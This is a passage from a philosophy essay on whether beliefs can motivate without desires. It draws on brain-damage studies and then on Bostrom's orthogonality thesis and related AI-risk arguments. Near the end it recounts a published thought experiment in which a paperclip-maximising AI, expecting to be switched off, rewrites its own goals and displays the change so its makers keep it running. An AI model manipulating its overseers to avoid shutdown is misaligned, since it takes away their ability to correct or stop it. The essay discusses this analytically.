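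This goes beyond the evidence, because the two questions differed in more than the verb. The phrase "at least on some level" invites a yes about anyone who once had the belief. The politician who never supported helping the poor is not a good test of this, because nothing in his story suggests that he ever thought he should. The researchers also mention a 2013 study by Strandberg and Björklund, who asked whether a woman called Anna could think she is morally required to give to the starving even if she is not at all motivated to. In most versions of the story, a majority said yes. That question left out "on some level", so the answers are better evidence that many people think someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it.

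Even if people have two concepts of belief, the anti-Humean is no better off. If a thick belief includes a motivation by definition, a Humean can describe it as a thin belief together with a desire. To refute the Humean theory, the anti-Humean needs a case in which a thin belief motivates someone by itself.

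## Brain damage that spares reasoning and impairs motivation or choice

If beliefs and desires are separate states, brain damage might impair one and spare the other. Neurologists have described two kinds of patient who seem to fit. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, can do well on tests of reasoning and still make disastrous decisions. People with damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to start movements, can answer difficult questions but may do almost nothing unless somebody prompts them. Ventromedial patients still want things, however, so we can't describe both groups as having kept their reason and lost their desires.

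### Patient EVR

The man known as EVR was happily married with two children and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* When he was 35, surgery to remove a large brain tumour damaged his ventromedial cortex on both sides. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the results in 1985. EVR lost his savings in a reckless business venture, couldn't keep a job and went through two divorces. He would drive around for hours trying to choose a restaurant. Yet his measured intelligence was superior, and people took him for a malingerer. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report that researchers had earlier called changes like his "pseudopsychopathy", because such patients can seem as callous and irresponsible as psychopaths.

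In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR still knew how people ought to behave. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions, and discuss moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio later wrote that EVR, after listing many options, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

EVR was only one patient, and the tests used imaginary situations. They did not require him to choose an option and live with the consequences, which he found difficult outside the laboratory.

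### The Iowa gambling task

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tried to reproduce this difficulty with a card game. The player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws there will be. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, and each card from C and D wins $50. Some cards also carry losses, totalling $1,250 per ten cards from A or B and $250 per ten from C or D. Ten cards from A or B therefore lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250.

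The researchers compared 44 healthy people with a small group of patients with ventromedial damage, including EVR. The healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept choosing the bad ones.

The patients might have been unusually attracted by rewards, indifferent to punishments, or unmoved by future consequences. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a reversed version of the game, in which punishments came at once and rewards came later, helped distinguish these explanations. Players had to accept large immediate losses to do well. Healthy people learned to do this, but the patients again did badly, which suggests that they had trouble with the future rather than with rewards or punishments as such.

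In 1997 Bechara and colleagues stopped the game at intervals to ask ten healthy people and six patients what they thought was going on. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat. Before the healthy people could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to reach for one. The patients showed no sweat response before reaching for a bad deck. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

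Damasio explained these results with the somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily feelings learned from past outcomes steer people away from bad options. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged part of the evidence by giving the game to 20 healthy people and asking more detailed questions. By the time players chose well, they could nearly always say which decks were better, so unconscious feelings weren't needed to explain their choices. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* counts this among the most prominent criticisms of the hypothesis. The criticism doesn't explain the three patients, though, since they also knew which decks were better.

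The order of the cards may be part of the explanation. Deck B has no losses until the ninth card, so the bad decks look best at first and players have to change their minds. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that ventromedial patients played about as well as healthy people once the cards were rearranged to remove this early attraction. If so, the patients' main difficulty in the original game was giving up a preference they had already formed.

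These three patients seem to believe that deck D pays better without being moved by that belief. If they wanted to win, their behaviour is as awkward for a Humean as for a rationalist, because the belief is about means, and Humeans expect it to move anyone who wants to win. Sinhababu could say that the $100 on the next card was vivid to the patients and the eventual loss was hard to picture. They would then be an extreme case of the man who stays up watching *Buffy*, who doesn't lack desires.

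### Preferences that will not keep still

Fellows and Farah also studied simpler choices, with nothing to learn and no money at stake. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava et al., 2012) describes their 2007 experiment, in which people chose between pairs of famous people, colours and foods. Patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than those with other frontal damage to make circular choices. For example, someone might choose apples over pears and pears over plums, but plums over apples.

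This seemed to show that the patients could no longer compare values. But a person can also choose in a circle because her preferences waver. She might usually prefer apples to plums but feel differently when asked. Counting circular choices can't distinguish these possibilities if she faces each choice only once.

In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) therefore gave the same choices repeatedly to 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles, with ten pairs in each category and each pair shown 15 times. The researchers then tested whether each person's choices fitted a model in which every choice follows a consistent ranking, but the ranking can change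 from one choice to the next.

In a separate set of choices, each made only once, the ventromedial patients chose against their own overall ranking about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for healthy people. This resembled the earlier results. People with other frontal damage did so 9 per cent of the time, so this measure may not be specific to ventromedial damage. But in the repeated choices, none of the ventromedial patients' 39 sets of answers departed significantly from the model, whereas 5 of the healthy people's 60 sets did. The ventromedial patients' preferences were more variable than other people's but not circular.

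So the patients could still compare values, but the values they compared were unstable. This fits EVR's trouble choosing a restaurant better than the idea that he had no desires, since he wanted dinner enough to drive around for hours looking for it.

### Whether ventromedial patients are real amoralists

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, used these patients against strict motivational internalism, on which moral judgements always come with some motivation. She calls them "walking counterexamples":

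1. The patients believe that they ought to do certain things. They learned moral concepts before their injuries and still reason normally about moral questions.
2. They have no motivation to do those things, as their behaviour and their missing skin responses suggest.
3. Therefore, a person can have a moral belief without any motivation to act on it.

Michael Cholbi denied the first premise, arguing that the patients do not really have moral beliefs and that internalism best explains why such beliefs usually come with motivation. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies replies that Cholbi cannot account for the patients' behaviour without attributing moral beliefs to them. She is right that an internalist needs some evidence, besides the missing motivation, that the patients lack these beliefs.

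Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine offered a more careful objection. The tests show that patients can say what someone in a story ought to do, but internalism is about a person's judgement of what she herself ought to do now. A patient who discusses a story about a stolen drug intelligently might still never form the judgement "I ought to keep my appointment this afternoon", and in that case he would not be a counterexample to internalism.

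There is also some evidence that ventromedial damage changes moral judgement itself. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients are more likely to approve of pushing a man in front of a trolley to save several other people. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, they can also be indifferent to breaches of moral rules and have little empathy for the victims. These findings make it harder to infer from EVR's good results on one set of tests that his moral judgement was intact. But approving of the push doesn't show that a patient has no moral beliefs, since many healthy utilitarians approve of it too.

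The second premise seems to me the weaker one. People can fail to do something they have some motivation to do, and an internalist needs only a little motivation. The absence of sweating doesn't show a lack of motivation either, since people post letters and brush their teeth without sweating. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the offer is refused. Ventromedial patients refuse unfair offers *more* often than other people. They may do this out of anger and not a sense of justice, but they are giving up money to reject an unfair offer, so it is hard to describe them as unmoved by unfairness.

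If Roskies were right, the Humean would have an actual case of a moral belief without a matching desire. An anti-Humean such as Shafer-Landau could still say that a moral belief has the power to motivate and that the injury blocks this power. To rule this out, one would have to know how the belief worked before the injury.

### Patients who start nothing

In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a man with brain damage after a wasp sting. He had no paralysis and his intellect was largely intact, but he sat all day doing nothing and, when asked, said that nothing was on his mind. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. Brain scans of seven of them also showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, although the visible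 damage was elsewhere. Laplane called the condition a loss of psychic self-activation, and neurologists now often call it auto-activation deficit.

Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, collects several cases. A 19-year-old woman in Corsica sat down on a bench in the village square one morning and was still there after sunset. On another day she lay under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburned because she didn't follow the shade as it moved. A retired police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as his old favourites. Such patients usually do things properly if someone tells them to, but they stop when the prompting stops, and sometimes they don't respond to prompting at all.

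They don't seem depressed. They report no sadness, and many report no thoughts between questions. Habib thinks the damage interrupts a circuit that turns emotion into action. In support, he cites patients with damage at other points on the same circuit. One was a travelling salesman who became passive and indifferent after two small strokes in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. His memory and abstract reasoning were also impaired at first. Those problems gradually disappeared over the next year but his inertia remained, so poor reasoning is unlikely to explain it.

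Apathy has other causes too. *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* distinguishes three kinds: emotional, in which people feel little concern; cognitive, in which they have trouble planning; and behavioural, in which they start little of their own accord. Auto-activation deficit belongs to the behavioural kind, and *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* describes it as the most severe form. Someone who sits still all day could have any of these problems, so inertia alone does not show that a desire is missing.

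### Squeezing harder for money

In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested how seeing a reward leads to working for it. They compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, the amount of money at stake varied, and participants' winnings depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance to see whether the money affected participants emotionally.

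Both groups adjusted their grip equally well when following instructions, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit did not squeeze harder when there was more to win, whereas the Parkinson's patients did. They could squeeze harder when told to, so weak muscles can't explain the difference. If the skin responses are a fair measure of emotion, complete indifference to money can't explain it either.

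Not all strokes cause the problem either. In *To engage or not engage*, a later study of stroke patients and healthy people, the patients had a weaker grip overall, but both groups squeezed harder for larger rewards, and by about the same amount.

Schmidt's results fit poorly with the view that a desire is a single thing that an injury either removes or leaves intact. If a desire for money is a disposition to do what one thinks will get it, as Smith says, the patients seem to have lost it, or something is blocking it. If it is a tendency to respond emotionally to the prospect of money, they seem to have kept it. Sinhababu treats effects on action and on feeling as signs of the same state. His theory can allow for an injury that stops the state from affecting action but not feeling, but then we can no longer tell from the feeling whether the state will move anyone to act.

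*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a single patient in more detail. KD was 41 when strokes damaged part of his basal ganglia on both sides. Though his intelligence was normal and he wasn't depressed, he stopped being outgoing, lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered".

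In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and then had to look at a target as fast as possible. The reward shrank with every fraction of a second after green, and looking too early brought a small fine. Since it takes about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, the only way to win much was to risk starting before the green light. Healthy people did this on 42 per cent of trials and KD on 8 per cent. In a second test, only one side of the screen paid out at a time. Healthy people moved their eyes slightly faster towards that side, but KD was equally fast in both directions.

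An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD responded much faster towards the rewarded side. In the traffic-light test, his early responses rose from 14 per cent in the first hundred trials to 43 per cent in the last. Healthy people given the same drug showed no such change. Most of KD's improvement disappeared when the researchers stopped the drug. He later took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. He became more talkative and sociable, found a job, and scored in the normal range on an apathy questionnaire.

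One patient can't show how well levodopa would work for others, and some of KD's improvement probably came from practice. But the improvement reversed when he stopped taking the drug, so practice is unlikely to explain all of it. He presumably knew all along that a job would bring in money, so a new belief about jobs didn't get him to look for one.

More recent work suggests that "motivation" covers at least two things. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* separates a directing effect, which sets the current goal, from an energising effect, which determines how vigorously someone pursues it. When healthy people squeezed a grip for money, activity in a dopamine pathway was related to how hard they squeezed but not to how quickly they began. Philosophers usually expect a desire to explain both the goal and the effort. In KD's case, it is not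 obvious whether the drug made him want a job, or whether he already wanted one and the drug enabled him to make the effort.

### The professor who acted because he ought to

One of Habib's patients sounds like someone who acts on reason without desire, as rationalists think a person can. He was a 60-year-old university professor who had been so energetic that he started work at three in the morning, until he had several tiny strokes in the basal ganglia. For more than seven years afterwards he seemed neither bored nor anxious. He still went to meetings and taught occasionally. He told his doctors, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm". He had no appetite and said he ate only on principle.

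A rationalist can say that the professor's belief that he ought to eat moved him without a desire. His case is a bigger problem for Sinhababu than that of the imaginary student who revises out of duty, because Sinhababu predicts that someone who acts for a reason will show signs of desire, and the professor seems to have shown almost none.

A Humean can reply in several ways. The professor described his teaching as routine, so he may have done it out of old habit. He also said he had to force himself to get up, and something must have made him try. Schmidt's patients reacted emotionally to money even though it didn't affect how hard they squeezed, so the professor may also have had reactions that his face and behaviour didn't show. No one reports checking whether he was relieved when a lecture was cancelled. These replies leave open the possibility that he had a desire, but they give no positive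 evidence of one.

The case also poses some difficulty for rationalists. If beliefs about what one ought to do could lead to action independently of the circuits that respond to rewards, damage to those circuits should have left the professor without pleasures but still doing his duty. But he also did far less of what he ought to do. He taught only sometimes and never took the initiative in speaking at meetings. The police officer and the woman in Corsica did hardly anything without prompting.

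I don't think this refutes the rationalist, because these patients lose their spontaneous thoughts along with their spontaneous actions. If the niece had such an injury, she might sit on the sofa all evening because it never occurs to her that she ought to visit her aunt. That wouldn't show that her belief failed to move her, since she wouldn't be thinking about it. Her mother could get her onto the bus by telling her to go, but then she might be acting on an instruction and not on her own judgement.

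A better test would be to ask her what she believes she ought to do this evening and then say nothing more, so that she is prompted to think but not told to act. If she answers that she ought to visit her aunt and stays where she is, she is probably a better example of moral judgement without motivation than EVR was. If she gets ready to go, the rationalist has some evidence that her conclusion moved her, although a Humean could still say that it did so by awakening a desire.

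The professor's reasoning was not completely intact, either. On a card-sorting test in which people must work out a rule from feedback, he failed to find even the first rule after 50 attempts. His general intellect and memory were otherwise normal, so this failure probably doesn't explain why he sat in silence until his doctor spoke. But it is a reason not to treat him as someone who had lost only his desires.

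### Depressed people who still want things

Stocker and Smith used depression to argue that a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. For example, a depressed woman may still believe she ought to look after her sick uncle but have no motivation to do it. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, replies that a depressed person can, in the same way, have a *desire* without being motivated by it.

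He quotes Caitlin Davies, who described her depression in a 2010 television series. She wanted to go outside and be with her friends, but "it doesn't matter how much you want to do something, you just can't". Russell Goddard had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it so that he would be well enough for his son's wedding. On the day, he couldn't get out of bed, and he was heartbroken. One would naturally say that Goddard wanted very much to be there.

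Swartzer thinks that the argument from depression depends on a general principle, and that the principle proves too much:

1. If someone can be in a state without being motivated to act accordingly, that state cannot be the ultimate source of motivation.
2. Depressed people can judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it.
3. Therefore, moral judgements are not an ultimate source of motivation.
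4. But depressed people can also *want* to do something without being motivated to do it.
5. Therefore, by the same principle, desires are not an ultimate source of motivation either.

Humeans accept (3) but can't accept (5). They could insist that a desire always motivates, so Goddard either had some motivation or didn't want to go. But if he had no motivation, they would have to say that he didn't want to support his son, and perhaps that he didn't care about his son's happiness. This is very hard to believe of a man who was heartbroken at missing the wedding.

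They could instead say that Goddard's motivation was too weak for him to notice, but an internalist can then say the same about the woman with the sick uncle.

Alfred Mele suggests another answer. He thinks nobody can desire to do what she is convinced she can't do, though she may wish she could. Depressed people are often pessimistic, and psychologists have compared them to dogs that, after electric shocks they couldn't escape, stopped trying to escape even when they could. If Davies was sure she would fail, perhaps she only wished to see her friends. Swartzer doubts that wishes and desires differ in this way. Suppose Marty wishes he could travel back in time but thinks it impossible, and then learns that a friend may have built a time machine. It would be odd if this slight change in his beliefs gave him a new desire. He seems to have wanted to go all along. And if being sure they will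 fail explains why depressed people don't act on their desires, it could also explain why they don't act on their moral judgements.

Laboratory evidence partly supports Swartzer's description. Cléry-Melin and colleagues (2011), in *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, found that depressed patients, unlike healthy people, did not squeeze a handgrip harder when they could win more money. They were physically able to, since they did squeeze harder when emotionally aroused. They also *felt* that they had made more effort for larger rewards, although they hadn't produced more force. The money evidently made some difference to them, as one would expect if they still wanted it. But the result shows that depressed people can be badly wrong about how hard they are trying, so their reports of having no motivation may be unreliable too.

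Humeans do best to give up the principle in (1) and say that depression can block a desire without removing it. But then, as Gregory's comparison with beer suggested, depression could block a motivating moral belief in the same way, so Humeans can't use it to show that moral beliefs do not motivate by themselves. Swartzer also mentions evidence that depressed people lose more of their motivation to look after themselves than of their moral motivation, which makes depression an even less promising example of moral beliefs failing to motivate.

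### Desire and the reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder used neuroscience to argue that to desire something for its own sake is for one's brain to treat it as a reward. This means that representing it tends to drive a certain kind of learning, for which the signal in humans is a release of dopamine. On this account, action and pleasure are only typical effects of desire.

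This theory makes good sense of Goddard and of Schmidt's patients. An injury or illness could interrupt an intrinsic desire's path to action without removing the desire, so a person can want something and still do nothing. The theory also gives Humeans an argument. The reward system sends signals to the basal ganglia, which help to select and start voluntary movements. If this is how people act, desires influence what they do even when they are acting out of duty. KD's recovery supports this to some extent, since drugs that act on dopamine restored both his interest in work and his response to small sums of money.

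But a rationalist can accept all of this anatomy, because motivation may always pass through the reward system without starting there. If the niece's conclusion that she ought to visit her aunt can make her reward system treat a visit as a reward, her reasoning has produced a new desire, and claim (4), that reasoning cannot do this without starting from a desire, is false. The brain studies described here did not test this, because the researchers offered participants money, which the participants presumably already wanted. KD's recovery also does not show that dopamine is part of what a desire is, since dopamine may be only a background condition for action, like being awake.

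The patients show that the ability to answer questions and solve problems can survive damage that removes most spontaneous action. This supports the claim that Humeans like Sinhababu make about human psychology, but does not prove it. It is much weaker evidence about minds in general, because other kinds of mind might be able to act without the mechanism that humans depend on.

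## From the need for desire to any goal with any beliefs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best known of the writers on the risks of artificial intelligence who have used Hume to draw conclusions about minds very unlike ours. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, or about how many paperclips there are in the universe.

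One objection is that such a machine would learn a great deal and might learn that some things are good. If such beliefs necessarily produced good motives, no machine that intelligent could care only about paperclips. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) calls this the "motivating belief objection". Bostrom answers it with Hume's view that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, cannot motivate action. He adds that the Humean theory can support the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis does not presuppose it.

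Hume's view helps Bostrom less than it seems to. The objection is that beliefs would *produce* motives, and a Humean can accept this. Bostrom cites three modern defenders of the Humean theory: Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu. But Smith allows that beliefs can rationally lead to new desires, and Lewis's proof rules out only a fixed numerical link between beliefs and desires. Only Sinhababu's theory would block the objection, since it denies that anyone can reason from beliefs alone to a new desire, but he claims this only for human beings, so it doesn't apply to machines.

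### Arguments from what someone could build

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but his own arguments are about what kinds of machine could exist. One of them starts from an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately:

1. Suppose that someone builds an Oracle.
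2. Someone then connects it to a machine of ordinary human intelligence that has some goal G.
3. The second machine asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to, and takes the action that best achieves G.
4. Together, the two machines pursue G with superhuman skill.

Anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have goal G must therefore deny that Oracles are possible, or that even a machine of human intelligence could have G. Armstrong thinks the second denial is implausible for most goals, since humans include saints, serial killers and people who have eaten parts of themselves. This argument is better than the appeal to Hume because the human-level machine never has to ask the Oracle what is good, so it doesn't matter whether the answer would have motivated it.

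Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue along similar lines in "Orthogonality", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who can feed her family only by selling tiny titanium cubes will work out how to make a lot of them, and will keep going even though cubes are boring. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the same calculations could directly steer another mind that has no family to feed. That mind might get full marks in an ethics exam, but its calculations about goodness would have no effect on what it did.

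Hume complained that writers on morality slide from statements about what *is* to what *ought* to be. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page last updated in February 2025, Yudkowsky explains that he needs only the premise that people can answer some factual questions without evaluating anything, not Hume's stronger claim that nobody can derive an *ought* from an *is*. "Which plan would produce the most paperclips?" is a factual question of this kind, and a machine that always carried out the plan named in the answer would never have to consider what it ought to do.

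Yudkowsky admits that his thesis contradicts the view that knowing what is right must motivate anyone who knows it. A defender of that view can say that a machine that passes the ethics exam knows only what people call right. This resembles Hare's suggestion that some apparent amoralists use moral words in inverted commas. But the defender then concedes most of what Yudkowsky wants to show, since a machine could predict and outwit people without the kind of moral knowledge that would restrain it.

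### Two agents at a sluice

Decision theory offers a simple picture of how beliefs and goals could vary independently. Suppose a river is rising above a village, and two machines each have to decide whether to open a sluice. Both assign a probability of 0.8 to saving the village if they open it, and both are certain that doing so will waste a tonne of steel, because the gate will break. They differ only in how much they value these outcomes.

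| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of saving the village | 10 | 0 |
| Value of wasting the steel | −1 | −1 |
| Expected gain from opening the sluice | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 0.8 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Decision | Opens it | Leaves it shut |

More evidence about the flood would not change the second agent's decision. Even if it were certain that opening the sluice would save the village, it would still expect to lose 1 by opening it. The first agent would open the sluice if the probability of saving the village were anything above 0.1.

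The arithmetic shows that two agents could share these beliefs and consistently make opposite choices. It doesn't show that a mind could combine any beliefs with any values, because the formula assumes that we can fill in the two independently. Suppose that both agents also become certain that they *ought* to save the village. This new belief changes the calculation only if it raises the second agent's 0. A Humean will say that it need not. A rationalist will say that if the value stays at 0, the second agent is irrational or doesn't really have the belief. Decision theory can't settle this dispute, because it takes an agent's values as given.

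### What the inference leaves out

The claim that every action needs a desire doesn't imply that any desire could accompany any beliefs. Imagine a species whose members cannot believe that another creature is in pain without wanting the pain to stop. They never act without a desire, so the first of the four claims attributed to Hume is true of them. But none of them could have the second agent's values while believing that the villagers were about to suffer.

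To get from the need for desire to free recombination, the claim that any whole set of beliefs could go with any whole set of intrinsic desires, one has to add at least three premises:

1. Any belief is separable from any desire.
2. No belief produces or destroys an intrinsic desire.
3. The content of a desire puts no limits on which beliefs can accompany it.

The second premise matters most for a mind that keeps learning. Such a mind might briefly hold a combination of beliefs and desires, then lose it because the beliefs change the desires. This seems to happen in people. A man who has cared about a friend's happiness for its own sake may stop caring when he learns that the friend has been robbing him for years. Sinhababu's theory allows for this, because the man didn't reason his way out of caring. But the second premise is false whether the belief changed his desire through reasoning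 or in some other way.

Bostrom can reply that a machine need not be built like the man. His claim requires only that some machine could keep its goal while it learns, and the man's change of heart doesn't show that this is impossible.

### Hume's ban on necessary connections

Hume himself provides an argument for separability. He held that we cannot discover necessary connections between distinct things by thinking about them, and that whatever we can conceive apart could exist apart. He applied this to the passions in Book 2 of the *Treatise*. Love normally brings a desire for the loved person's happiness, but he saw no contradiction in supposing it might have brought a desire for their misery instead. If a belief and a desire are likewise distinct, either could exist without the other.

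A defender of besires will deny that beliefs and desires are always distinct. A less obvious problem comes from the most widely held theory of desire, which explains belief and desire in terms of each other. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means tending to do what would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On this theory, nothing could have beliefs without desires.

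Hume's ban still implies that the man who is now a husband could have existed without his wife. Similarly, it may imply that the brain state that is now the niece's desire to visit her aunt could exist without the one that is now her belief that her aunt is ill. But it doesn't imply that the first state would still be a desire to visit, because that depends on what the state does in combination with her other states.

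This is only a small problem for separability, since a mind could lack any *particular* desire and still have others to act on. It is a bigger problem for the next step, from pairs to whole sets. Any one runner in a race can take longer than the average time, but they can't all do so. Similarly, a person can be wrong about any one of their own desires, like the man who thought he walked past his former girlfriend's flat for the trees. It is much less clear that someone could have a full set of beliefs about their own desires, use them to plan their life, and be wrong about every one.

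Lewis extended Hume's ban from pairs to any number of things. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he proposed that copies of any distinct things could exist together in any arrangement, as long as there is room for them. Every combination of brain states would then be possible, but this would not guarantee that each combination is a mind with the corresponding beliefs and desires, for the same reason that applied to the niece's brain state.

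Even if the ban gave us every combination, it would also establish only a limited kind of possibility. Hume thought that fire without heat was conceivable too, and a mind that is possible only in this sense might be impossible to build under our laws of nature.

### What an interpreter could make of the combination

Davidson and Lewis thought that an agent's beliefs and desires have to make sense of what the agent does. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that someone could suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. The view doesn't require any particular internal mechanism.

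The second agent at the sluice leaves the gate shut, which fits a probability of 0.8 and a value of 0 for the village, but also fits a probability of 0.05 and a value of 10, since 0.05 × 10 − 1 is −0.5. To tell which is right, an interpreter has to look at the agent's other choices, such as whether it would bet that the village would survive if someone else opened the gate. According to Davidson, there is nothing more to having the belief than what a fully informed interpreter could learn this way.

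So far this restricts which beliefs and desires can go with which *behaviour*. It doesn't obviously restrict which beliefs can go with which desires, because most combinations would lead to some behaviour. But Lewis thought that too many combinations would fit the same behaviour. Someone who eats well and exercises might want a long life. In a 1983 paper, Lewis pointed out that a stranger desire, combined with suitably strange beliefs, could fit that behaviour too. His example was a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. He concluded that interpreters should prefer reasonable beliefs and desires to bizarre ones.

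If Lewis is right, free recombination is false. Some sets of beliefs and desires would always be rejected in favour of a more reasonable set that explains the same behaviour, so nobody could have them.

This does not rule out a machine that wants only paperclips. Suppose that a machine turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and finds another way whenever something stops it. We can reasonably interpret it as wanting paperclips, however odd that goal is. A charitable interpreter might suggest instead that it wants people to be happy and believes that paperclips make them happy. That interpretation is less reasonable, because a machine that is otherwise excellent at prediction would have to keep believing this even as it saw millions of people fleeing from paperclip factories.

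Davidson later went further and argued that we can interpret others only if we find that they share many of our values. If true, this would be a problem for orthogonality. But people can understand an opponent whose aims they don't share, and they can predict a chess program's moves without valuing its victory, as long as they understand how those moves help it win.

### Goals that need concepts, and goals that undo themselves

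The third premise, that a desire's content doesn't limit which beliefs can accompany it, is false. A creature can't want to reform the tax system unless it has the concept of a tax, and it can't have that concept without some beliefs about money and governments.

Bostrom accepts limits of this kind. He says that very complex motives might need more memory than a very unintelligent system has, and that a goal may have to be properly connected to an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal. Armstrong also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. These exceptions are no reason to worry less about superintelligence, since a more intelligent machine could have more of the goals that need sophisticated concepts.

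*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) suggests that goals and beliefs are more closely connected. On its theory, an agent's goals determine which differences between situations it represents, rather than being added to a neutral picture of the world, so goals and representations depend on each other. If so, the second agent at the sluice might never have formed a belief about the village, because the village's fate didn't affect anything it cared about. This is a good reason to doubt that agents with very different goals will *tend* to have the same beliefs. But the second agent could still acquire the first agent's beliefs if they were useful to it, for example if somebody paid it in steel to forecast floods.

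Other goals conflict with intelligence. Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", because an agent might want to be less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Such an agent would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He doesn't claim that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops.

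Development can cause trouble even for ordinary goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip machine that expects its makers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it would have no motive to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and lets them see the change. This is the best plan by its original goals, because it will make more paperclips if nobody switches it off.

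In this story, a belief about other people and a desire for paperclips together lead to a new intrinsic desire. The machine acquires this desire by altering itself, not by drawing a conclusion, so even Sinhababu could accept the story, but it still contradicts the second premise. Miller and colleagues say the story counts only against a strong version of orthogonality, on which intelligence and goals can be combined in *any* environment. A machine with no threatening rivals would not need to change its desires.

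### Replies that do without Hume

Free recombination is false as it stands, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a weaker claim. It concerns levels of intelligence, not whole sets of beliefs, so for each goal he needs only one possible highly intelligent mind with *some* set of beliefs compatible with that goal. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

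First, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a committed moral realist will expect moral beliefs to override the desire instead. A belief could also remove the desire, however strong it is. But the realist would have to show that moral beliefs do this in every possible mind, which is a strong claim.

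The second reply, the most convincing of the three, is that high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Bostrom is talking about intelligence, not rationality in a richer sense, and he borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He will choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Perhaps this is irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. Likewise, a machine might lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral facts fully, and be no worse at achieving its goals.

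Third, someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs or desires, in which case neither side's theory of motivation would apply to it. The review in Philosophical Disquisitions describes this as hard to imagine but perhaps possible.

### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Until recently, all of these machines were imaginary. Researchers can now ask similar questions about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting text. So far, the evidence that these models have something like beliefs is better than the evidence that they have desires.

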